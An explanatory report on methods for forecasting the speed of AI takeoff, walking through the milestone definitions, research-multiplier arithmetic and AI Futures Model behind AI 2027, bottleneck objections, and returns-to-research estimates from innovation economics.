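# Methods for forecasting the speed of AI takeoff, compared with research-multiplier models

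## What a takeoff forecast predicts

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating the research that improves it to far exceeding humans at intellectual work. Its speed is measured by how long that period lasts, and forecasts range from months to decades. A government can pass laws, test systems and correct its mistakes over ten years, but can do very little of this in ten weeks.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) is a detailed forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future published by a small group of forecasters in April 2025. The forecast assumes that AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company by March 2027, and estimates that superintelligence would follow about a year later.

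### Dates and durations

That forecast contains both a timeline, which is the date when AI reaches some level of ability, and a takeoff speed, which is the time AI takes to get from one level to another.

Two forecasters can agree on when AI will take over coding but disagree about takeoff speed. If both expect automated coding in January 2028, but one expects superintelligence in January 2029 and the other in January 2038, their takeoff speeds differ tenfold. Two people who both expect superintelligence in 2038 can also disagree about whether automated coding will come one year earlier or ten.

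Uncertainty about speed can be just as large within a single forecast. Even with the starting date fixed at March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

In everyday talk, "AI timelines" can mean different things. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, lists several possible meanings, including the arrival of an AI with certain capabilities, its effect on the physical world, the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover by AI. A forecast of one of these is a poor guide to the others.

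### The milestones

A takeoff forecast predicts the time between two endpoints. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses the following endpoints, which also work well enough for comparing other people's forecasts.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading company would keep it in preference to all its human software engineers |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | It does the work of the company's best coder, much faster and in many copies |
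| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | It fully replaces the best human AI researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Its lead over the best human AI researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the company's median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | It is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

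SC is similar to AC but somewhat more demanding. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, a company reaches SC when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which a company would rather lay off every human software engineer than stop using AI for software engineering.

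After either milestone, people still have to decide which experiments should use the chips and what the results mean, a skill that forecasters call research taste. With an SC, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect elite human scientists to direct large teams of AI agents, a job that a SAR then takes over.

The SIAR definition measures a lead as a multiple. If the best researcher in a company is worth three median ones, doubling that lead means multiplying by three twice, so a SIAR would be worth nine times as much as the best researcher.

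TED-AI and ASI cover all cognitive tasks, not just AI research. The definitions leave open whether SIAR or TED-AI comes first, because SIAR requires depth in a single field and TED-AI requires breadth. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect much of an AI's skill at AI research to carry over to other fields, so breadth would not require much more progress.

Some steps may take no time. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first SC will already be a SAR, because people are bad at guessing which skills will prove hard for machines. The forecast length of takeoff also depends on the choice of endpoints. Their median dates are March 2027 for SC (by assumption), July 2027 for SAR, November 2027 for SIAR and April 2028 for ASI. Takeoff therefore lasts about thirteen months from SC to ASI, or about nine from SAR to ASI.

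### Software, hardware and the feedback loop

AI improves for two broad reasons. Companies use more computing power, which is hardware progress, and they find better algorithms and data for turning it into capable systems, which is software progress. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying the computing power used to train a model by the efficiency of the software. If a company doubles its training compute and finds algorithms that need a quarter as much computation for the same result, its effective compute rises eightfold.

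The unit is convenient, but it becomes unreliable when software makes something possible that was impossible before. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still not play as well as the top programs. Similarly, perhaps no amount of extra computing power would bring an old algorithm up to the level of a new one, in which case there is no good answer to how many times more efficient the new one is.

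The feedback loop runs through software research, and it is already operating while people are still in charge. A researcher thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code for an experiment, runs it on the company's chips and interprets the results. The changes that work go into the next model. As AI takes over parts of this cycle, the company completes it faster, and the resulting model can take over more of the next cycle.

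Hardware also has a feedback loop, but it is slower because factories have to produce a better chip in quantity before it makes a difference, whereas a better algorithm can be used in a training run almost immediately. This is why so much of the debate is about a software intelligence explosion, a takeoff driven by better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

Automating all AI research would not guarantee a fast takeoff, because discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. If the AI systems doing the research improve faster than the problems get harder, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before it. Otherwise, progress slows even though machines are doing all the work.

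### Three measures of acceleration

"AI makes research ten times faster" can mean at least three things, and the differences between them are large.

If a researcher spends five days coding an experiment and five days waiting for it to run, AI that makes the coding ten times faster shortens the cycle from ten days to five and a half. The labor uplift in coding (how many times more productive AI makes the worker) is ten, but the progress multiplier (how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone) is only about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the multiplier would be no higher than two.

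Overall AI progress speeds up even less than software progress, because it also depends on training compute. Suppose software and growth in training compute have each contributed half of AI progress, and compute keeps growing as before. If software progress becomes 1.8 times as fast, overall progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same reasoning when they say that, at high multipliers, overall progress speeds up about half as much as software progress.

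So ten, 1.8 and 1.4 are all correct descriptions of one change in one laboratory.

The example is too rigid because real researchers would adapt. When code is quick to write, they can catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop a failing run early, design smaller experiments and give the chips to the most urgent project. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an SC would make coding about 100 times faster and software progress about five times faster, which is well above the ceiling of two but far below 100. Better choices of experiment can also raise progress above the ceiling, since an AI that picks experiments that are twice as informative doubles the rate of progress even if nothing in the laboratory runs faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland make this argument in reply to critics who cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits how much faster the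 whole can go.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, works through the same chain with figures from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding once took half of a researcher's time, and uses a standard economic formula in which

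researcher uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Research also needs chips, which AI assistance does not multiply. Kwa uses an estimate from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labor a weight of 0.55. With compute unchanged, research and development as a whole goes 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. This is the closest of the three figures to a progress multiplier.

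Kwa also argues against the rigid picture. If coding and other research work had to go together in fixed proportions, total code output could at most double, however fast the coding became, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. This argument relies on line count to measure output, and Kwa concedes that AI may write wordier code than people do, or code that nobody much needed. Still, the calculation shows how Anthropic could truthfully state in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress, even if researchers there were more than twice as productive at the time.

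The progress multiplier also differs from the pace of progress in that it depends on a hypothetical comparison, which matters for measuring it. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how many weeks a company would need, without any AI from after 2024, to match one week of its actual algorithmic progress, with almost no growth in compute in either case. They specify that the hypothetical company's workforce keeps growing as if automation had never happened. Otherwise, a company could raise its multiplier by firing people, without any change in its AI.

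The pace of progress, by contrast, is observable. It is the rate at which capabilities improve now relative to the rate in some earlier period, whatever the causes. If a company starts buying chips faster, its pace may rise while its multiplier stays the same. A chip shortage could also slow progress enough to hide a rise in the multiplier.

METR's investigation at Anthropic in 2026 produced figures for two of the three quantities. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, while benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR regards the staff estimates as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff put little effort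 into them and because individual gains do not speed up the company by the same amount. The two figures also measure different quantities, so they could differ even if the self-reports were perfectly accurate.

### The forms a forecast takes

Forecasters also report their results in different forms, including dates, probabilities and durations. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a date in November 2026, when they said that SAR would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development (quoted by thezvi). The same group gave a probability of 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028. *Takeoff Forecast* gives a duration of one year from SC to ASI.

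Other forecasts predict how much ordinary progress would fit into a shorter time. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate take only months. Kokotajlo and Lifland report a more specific forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who gave a 50% chance that fully automated AI research would compress three years of normal progress into one.

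Economists tend to prefer the growth rate of the whole economy as a measure of takeoff speed. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in less than three years at 30%.

Converting one form of forecast into another takes extra assumptions, and these cause a good deal of apparent disagreement. To work out which milestone AI will reach after making three years of progress in one year, a forecaster also has to estimate how far apart the milestones are. At a steady threefold pace, getting from SAR to ASI takes two years if the gap is six years of normal progress, and ten if it is thirty. Predicting economic growth rates takes still more assumptions. A company could have a SIAR in its data center while the wider economy grew at its usual rate, because other firms would need time to buy the new systems, build around them and reorganize their work.

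The model in *Takeoff Forecast* leaves out growth in the compute available for training and experiments, and it treats the values of the progress multipliers as certain. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from. They had said in the original that they would welcome other methods to complement theirs. The main alternatives are to estimate the returns to research effort from economic data, measure acceleration inside AI companies, extrapolate trends in capabilities and revenue, study long-run growth and historical precedent, or ask experts for their judgment.

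## How research-multiplier models calculate takeoff speed

A research-multiplier model starts with the time human researchers would need to reach the next milestone and divides it by the speedup that AI provides. Kokotajlo and Lifland used this method in *Takeoff Forecast*. By their median estimates, people working without AI would need 4 years to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), another 19 to reach a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and 95 more to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI). That adds up to 118 years of research, with the chips and the number of researchers held constant. With AI doing a growing share of the work, they expect it to take about one year.

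### The arithmetic

Lifland gave a simplified version of the calculation in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If people would need three years to get from SC to SAR, and an SC makes software progress five times as fast, the step takes 0.6 years. Dividing by the multiplier is fair because the human-only time already accounts for discoveries getting harder, which affects humans and AI alike.

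The full calculation also allows for the multiplier rising as AI improves. It is 5 at SC, 25 at SAR, 250 at SIAR and 2,000 at ASI. Between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially, so each equal share of the remaining work raises the multiplier by the same ratio. Halfway from SC to SAR it is about 11. If H is the human-only time and the multiplier goes from m₁ to m₂, adding up the time spent at each speed gives

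calendar time = (H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁).

The first factor is how long the step would take if AI stayed as helpful as it was at the start. The second reduces that time because AI becomes more helpful along the way. From SC to SAR, the first factor is 4/5 = 0.8 years and the second is 0.8/ln 5 ≈ 0.5. Multiplying them gives 0.40 years, or nearly five months.

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Calendar time | Calendar time with every multiplier halved |
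|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.80 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.59 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.32 years |
| Total, before rounding | 118 years | | 0.85 years | 1.71 years |

The step that would take people longest is the quickest for AI, at about two months.

The published results differ a little from these because they come from a simulation that draws the human-only times at random from wide distributions. The published median for SC to SAR is 0.3 years, not 0.4, because in 15% of the runs the first SC is already a SAR and the step takes no time. The overall median therefore falls at about the 41st percentile of the other runs, where the human-only time is about 3.4 years and the calendar time is about 0.34 years.

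The simulation has the opposite effect on takeoff as a whole. The steps in the table add up to ten months, but the published median dates for SC and ASI are thirteen months apart. Each step has a small chance of taking extremely long, which usually makes the median of the total higher than the sum of the medians.

Halving every multiplier, or doubling every human-only time, would double the length of takeoff to about 20 months. Whether the multiplier keeps rising matters much more. If it reached 25 at SAR and then stayed there, the remaining 114 years of human research would take about four and a half years, and takeoff would last about five years. If it never rose above 5, takeoff would last almost 24 years. So the forecast of a one-year takeoff depends mostly on the multipliers of 250 and 2,000, which apply to AI systems far more capable than any person.

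### Where the human-only times come from

The four-year estimate for going from SC to SAR is a weighted guess based on what the first SC might lack. Apart from the 15% chance that it lacks nothing, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 25% chance that new training environments could teach the missing skills without more compute, and they estimate that this would take human engineers about two years. They give a 30% chance that the skills would need much more compute to train, so researchers would first have to make training more efficient. They give another 30% chance to a scientific obstacle, such as an architecture that needs too much data to learn how to do research. They guess that each of these last two cases would take about five years, with a range of 2 to 15, because AI researchers overcame many similar barriers in the past decade.

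The 19 years from SAR to SIAR come from a formula. It assumes that each doubling of all the research done so far improves the AI researchers by the same factor, a form of diminishing returns borrowed from Tom Davidson's work. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI matches a company's median researcher after the equivalent of 10 years of research at the 2025 rate, and matches the best researcher five years later. Going from median to best therefore takes 1.5 times as much total research. By definition, a SIAR leads the best researcher by twice as much as the best leads the median, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more:

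15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75 years, which is about 19 years more than 15.

The result is very sensitive to the five years assumed for going from median to best, which is a guess with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. If that takes one year, the step from SAR to SIAR takes 2.3 years; if it takes ten, the step takes 60; and if it takes 25, almost 400. The published 80% interval for the step is 2.3 to 380 years.

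The forecast measures the last step, from SIAR to ASI, in units of this jump. An ASI has to outclass the best people in an entire profession, not just in one company, which takes slightly less than one jump. It also has to do this in every field, which takes about half a jump because skill at AI research should carry over to other work. Lifland raised the total from 1.25 jumps to 1.5 to allow for diminishing returns. The median values give about 80 years, and the full simulation gives a median of 95 years with an 80% interval from 2.4 to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, although they can imagine progress on a fixed stock of chips nearly stopping before it reaches ASI.

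All the uncertainty in these calendar times comes from the human-only times, because the simulation gives each multiplier a single fixed value. With SC fixed at March 2027, the 80% interval for SAR runs from that same month to March 2028, and the interval for SIAR runs from May 2027 to 2034. The last step alone could take from four days to more than a century. The published upper limit for SAR to SIAR is 56 years. This is probably a misprint for 5.6, because 380 human-only years come to 5.9 calendar years in the formula, and 56 would be hard to reconcile with an upper limit of 2034.

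Lifland told AXRP that he considers the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Researchers can compare good and bad colleagues or imagine working with fewer chips, but nobody has spent 95 years trying to improve an AI that is already better at research than any human.

### Where the multipliers come from

The SC multiplier of 5 comes from a list of ways a company could use almost instant coding to get more out of its chips. The most important is to concentrate the chips on one project at a time. Suppose a company's best team normally has 20% of the chips. If it got all of them, it might go only 1.5 times as fast, because most of the chips would be idle while the team wrote code. With an SC writing the code almost instantly, the team could go about five times as fast, so it would be worth making the other teams wait. Kokotajlo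 and Lifland guess that concentrating chips this way makes research as a whole 1.5 to 3 times faster.

They also include factors of 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 for wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs, and 1.1 to 1.5 for designing more elaborate experiments. A penalty of 0.8 to 1 accounts for copies of one AI sharing the same blind spots. Multiplying the factors gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. They lower this estimate to 5.

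Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods for estimating the SAR multiplier. The first extends the same list, with larger factors and two new ones for research taste, and gives 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. The other two rely on small informal surveys and give 26 and 24.

| Respondents | What they estimated | Answer | How the forecast uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 people in a Twitter poll | Speedup from ten times the compute | Median between 1.2 and 2 times | As background for the next estimate |
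| 6 AI safety researchers on Slack | Speed with a tenth of the compute | Median 0.6 of normal | Lowered to 0.4 |
| 8 friends of the forecasters with experience at OpenAI or Google DeepMind | Speedup if everyone were as good as the best researcher, compared with everyone being median | Median 6.25 times | Square root, 2.5 |
| 5 current or former employees of leading AI companies | Speedup in overall AI progress from 30 copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast | 1.5 to 20 times, averaging about 5 | Multiplied by 2 and by 2.5 |

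The method that gives 26 starts by imagining that everyone in the company works 30 times as fast. They have the same chips as before, so for each hour of work they have only a thirtieth of the compute. The six Slack respondents thought they would work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of the compute, but Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research at the leading companies relies more on compute. Extrapolating from a tenth to a thirtieth, they get 22%, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make it nearly 8, but this is a small error compared with the others.)

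They then multiply by 3 because there are also 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 because every AI is as good as the company's best researcher. The 2.5 is the square root of the gain from replacing all-median researchers with all-best ones, because they assume that a real company, which already has some excellent people, is halfway between the two. Finally, they multiply by between 0.25 and 0.95 to account for the loss of diversity. The result is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

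The method that gives 24 starts from the five employees' average answer of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double that average to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiply by the same 2.5 for quality. The 90% interval is 5 to 112.

The agreement between 26 and 24 surprised the forecasters and made them more confident in 25. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods use the 2.5 from the same eight friends and both depend on the forecasters' own adjustments. Without the change from 0.6 to 0.4, the first method would have given about 50. The six individual answers to that question ranged from 0.2 to 1, which would put the initial speedup between 3 and 30.

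The rejected figure of 417 also casts doubt on the SC multiplier, which was estimated only from the kind of list that produced 417. The five employees also tended to overestimate when they broke the question into parts. Their separate estimates for debugging, prioritizing and so on multiplied to about 14, almost three times their direct answer. If the list for SC is too high by the same proportion, an SC would make software progress only about twice as fast, and the step from SC to SAR would take about nine months, four more than before. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this problem with the method and count it as one reason for a lower estimate.

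The last two multipliers come from the eight friends' estimates alone. Considering only research taste, they estimated that a company of its best researchers would make progress 3.25 times as fast as a company of its median ones. A SIAR is two such jumps above a SAR, and 3.25 × 3.25 is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. Another 1.25 tenfold jumps would multiply it by 18, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce this to 8 to account for diminishing returns, which brings the multiplier to 2,000.

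So the two numbers that matter most for a one-year takeoff come from extrapolating eight people's opinions about the differences between their colleagues. Those opinions have some value because these people had seen the research up close. But a gap between two humans is weak evidence of how much more an AI could learn from the same experiments than the best human does, and the forecast depends on the AI's advantage being very large.

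### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the research process and calculates the multiplier from it, instead of assigning a multiplier to each milestone. The simulation repeats the following loop.

1. The AI's current level, measured in effective compute, determines how many coding tasks it can do and how efficiently.
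2. Human and AI coding labor combine with the chips set aside for experiments to determine how much experimenting the company can do. A shortage of either one holds back the other.
3. Research taste determines how much the company learns from those experiments.
4. What it learns adds to a growing stock of research, which makes the software more efficient, with diminishing returns.
5. Software efficiency times training compute gives the new level of effective compute, and the loop starts again.

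Unlike the earlier forecast, the model lets the company's supply of chips grow during takeoff. It also includes diminishing returns to adding workers. With the default settings, a hundred times as many coders working in parallel get about as much done as the original coders working ten times as fast.

In this model, faster coding can speed up software progress only to a point, because the company still has to wait for its experiments to run. Lifland recalled in the AXRP interview that infinitely fast coding would make software progress about 15 times faster if chips and research taste stayed the same. Research taste has no such limit until it approaches the best any intelligence could do. If an AI's taste becomes five times better, every experiment is worth five times as much, however long it takes to run.

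The fastest takeoffs in the model therefore depend on a feedback loop in taste. Better taste leads to better software, and better software gives the next AI better taste. The group calls it a taste-only singularity if this loop alone, without better coding or more chips, keeps making each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. Two quantities determine whether it happens:

- m is how many times taste grows tenfold when software efficiency grows tenfold
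- β is how many times the stock of research has to grow tenfold for the same gain in efficiency

Both m and β are usually fractions. The singularity happens if m is greater than β, because each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

Lifland's median values are about 0.25 for m and 0.32 for β. At these values, making software ten times as efficient takes about 2.1 times as much accumulated research but improves taste only about 1.8 times. Because taste improves slightly more slowly than difficulty grows, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In the earlier forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold speedup takes a little over a year and a half under the earlier forecast and 13 years under the new one.

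Lifland's median case therefore changed from an explosion driven by software alone to a loop that slows down unless something other than software contributes. Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. There was almost no direct evidence about research taste, so the group based that estimate on how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other skills.

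A taste-only singularity occurs in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings, and in 17% each doubling speeds up at least as much as in the earlier forecast. Many of the other simulations still reach ASI fairly soon, because the company keeps adding chips and automating more of its coding.

With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from Automated Coder (AC) to ASI in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it takes less than three. Lifland then adjusted these by judgment to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs chips, builds them and automates the wider economy, which could matter a good deal within three years. A company with plenty of AI labor could also switch to kinds of research that need fewer chips. Lifland told AXRP that his median for this period was two years and his 80th percentile probably ten. These figures all predate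 the group's August 2026 changes to the model.

The AI Futures Model has many settings, and few come from direct measurement. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) checks how much this matters by using a smaller version with deliberately conservative assumptions. The smaller version does not rely on full automation of coding or on superhuman research taste. In its median result, AI still does more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. This suggests that very large speedups do not depend on every detail of the larger model. But METR built the smaller model from the larger one, so any mistake in their shared assumptions would affect both.

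In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added training runs to its takeoff simulation, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Previously, the simulated company benefited from a better algorithm as soon as it found one, which made takeoff too fast. A real company has to train an AI model with the new algorithm before that model can do research. In the 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected retraining to matter little, partly because a company could keep improving an existing model instead of starting from scratch.

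In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows why this delay is so important. He calls the time each feedback loop takes the generation time, and proves that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time quickly shrinks toward zero. Progress could still be extremely fast with a fixed generation time. But the two months the 2025 forecast allows between SIAR and ASI would leave room for only two consecutive training runs of one month each. Those two runs would have to incorporate what people would need 95 years to discover.

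Other changes in the same update push toward a faster takeoff. Lifland concluded from early results by P-Zero Research, which tests AI on research taste, that taste was improving faster than he had assumed, so he raised the settings that determine m. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast for this update, however, expects more delays that nobody has thought of, so in a quarter of his simulations he makes the period from AC to TED-AI last at least six months.

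### Can bottlenecks hold back the multiplier?

The best-known objection to these multipliers uses Amdahl's law. If AI can't speed up a tenth of the work at all, the whole can go at most ten times as fast. A multiplier of 25 therefore requires that at most 4% of the work stay at human speed. A multiplier of 2,000 lowers that limit to 0.05%, or one hour a year for someone who works 2,000 hours.

The software engineer Steve Newman made this argument in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Besides designing and running experiments, developing an AI model involves tasks such as collecting and cleaning data, building evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. Some of these will be harder to automate than others. In Newman's experience, such bottlenecks often start to hurt when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast, so he thinks forecasting a 2,000-fold speedup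 assumes that everything will go right.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of the objection. They argued that AI can make up for a slow step by choosing better experiments. Newman accepts this when progress is just the number of experiments times their quality, but doubts that real AI development is so simple. If nobody can tell whether a model's answers to subjective questions are improving, for example, choosing better experiments elsewhere won't help much. Good judgment about experiments is also an advanced skill, so AI may not have it early enough to get around the first bottlenecks.

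Ryan Greenblatt gave a stronger answer in the discussion that followed. By definition, a SAR does everything the best human researchers do, much faster, so it leaves no human work for Amdahl's law to apply to. In a follow-up post, *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman agreed that he had misunderstood the milestones and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached them.

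Defining a SAR as having no weak spots makes a high multiplier easier to believe, but it also makes a SAR harder to build. Newman therefore thought that the human-only time from SC to SAR might need to be longer. In the formula, this matters only if the estimate is very far off. Tripling the time to 12 years adds about ten months to takeoff, while raising it to 40 years adds more than three and a half years.

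The definition also doesn't apply to the superhuman coder (SC), which only has to be superhuman at engineering. People still choose the experiments at that stage because the AI can't do it for them. Amdahl's law therefore applies as Newman said, and Kokotajlo and Lifland already account for it when they convert a hundredfold speedup in coding into a multiplier of 5.

Beyond SAR, the bottleneck is chips and time, because defining an AI as more skilled does not make its experiments finish sooner. Greenblatt agreed that this was the main question. He thought that much better taste and flawless engineering could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He reasoned that a company's best researcher probably uses compute about ten times as well as its median one, and squared that ratio to estimate that a SIAR would be 100 times better than the best researcher. The eight people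 in the forecasters' survey had put the difference in taste at a factor of 3.25. Squaring that gives a SIAR an advantage of only about 10 times.

Another reply to Newman reversed the argument by imagining a company with as many chips as OpenAI but only 300 mediocre researchers, who think 100 times more slowly than normal people. This company would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI does, which suggests that better and faster researchers should be able to speed progress up. This is a fair reason to doubt that today's researchers are near the limit of how much researchers can speed up progress. But the two cases aren't quite symmetrical, because slow researchers can leave most of their chips idle, while fast researchers who are already using every chip can only make further gains by learning more from each computation.

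Researchers can also do only so much work in parallel, since some experiments can't start until others have finished. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company running 200,000 copies of a SAR, and count having 30 times as many workers as only a threefold speedup. A July 2026 report in *The future of AI*, the research institute Epoch AI's collection of forecasting work, argues that such limits could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

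Greenblatt concluded that the forecast's multipliers are too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. These errors partly cancel out, and he expected a somewhat slower takeoff overall, with a substantial chance of a much slower one. The bottleneck argument seems to support a similar conclusion. It gives little reason to expect the multiplier to get stuck at 2 or 3 once AI can do every part of a researcher's job, but much better reason to doubt that it will go from 25 to 2,000 within a few months on the same chips.

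## Estimating takeoff from the returns to research effort

A research-multiplier model requires someone to guess how much an AI far better than any human would speed up research. Economists who study innovation instead compare how fast a technology improved in the past with how fast the research effort behind it grew. They fit a law to the two and work out what it implies once AI supplies the effort. Forecasters who use this method don't have to choose a multiplier for each milestone, but they do have to assume that a law fitted to human researchers, who had more chips every year, will also hold for AI researchers whose stock of chips stays the same.

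### The threshold

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the law with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down. If it takes four, they again need two months, because the larger workforce exactly offsets the added difficulty.

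The returns to research, r, turn this into a number. They measure how many times the software level doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. If E is that cumulative research, the software level is proportional to E^r, so doubling it means multiplying E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But when AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of the software also doubles the amount of research done per month. Dividing one by the other gives

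time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

This is less than 1 only if r is greater than 1, in which case progress accelerates. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 months | 4.8 months |
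| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months | 11 days |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months | 1.3 days |
| 4 | 41% shorter | 2.5 months | 7 hours |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 shortens the time those doublings take by a year and a half, while raising it from 2 to 4 shortens it by less than a month.

Progress continues even when r is below 1. In Eth and Davidson's example, with r at 0.7, the software still becomes about 30 times better in the first year. They guess that this is roughly as fast as the best AI systems were improving in 2025 from all causes, including more chips. The table leaves out the effort that researchers waste by working on the same thing at the same time. Allowing for this would bring every row closer to steady exponential growth.

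The same threshold follows from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of researchers, growth slows down. In 2026, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek used a version in which A is the efficiency of AI researchers, so the number of AI researchers is the stock of chips times A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that substituting this for L raises the exponent on A to 1 + λ − β. Growth is then faster than exponential if r, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1.

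Taken literally, the equation with r above 1 gives infinitely good software on a definite date, just over nine months away in the table's 1.2 row. Nobody expects this, because the equation must fail before then, and r must fall toward zero as software approaches the best that the chips can run. Eth and Davidson think software may be a long way from that limit. They estimate that a human brain does about 10^24 operations while growing up, and that the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10^26, so training could become at least a hundred times more efficient before it matched the brain.

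### Measuring r

If software efficiency and research effort have both grown exponentially for a long time, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of 4, which they advise readers to treat with particular caution.

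Researchers at Epoch AI did this more carefully for image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. They measured effort by counting the people who published papers in the field, and found an r of 1.4. Estimates for other fields are quite different. The table combines figures from Eth and Davidson with some collected in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

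| What became more efficient | Central estimate of r | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Running AI models at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Learning from less data in games | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include 1. The chess programs and logic solvers also have little in common with language models, and nobody knows whether the AI that automates research will resemble any of these.

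Both growth rates are hard to measure. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by research growth of 0.86, both in natural-log units per year. The research figure means that research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. If many new hires contributed less than existing staff, real effort grew more slowly and r is higher. The efficiency figure combines four estimates, and the most relevant comes from the price of running open models that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science. After removing the effect of better hardware, that price fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Using this estimate alone would raise r to 1.36.

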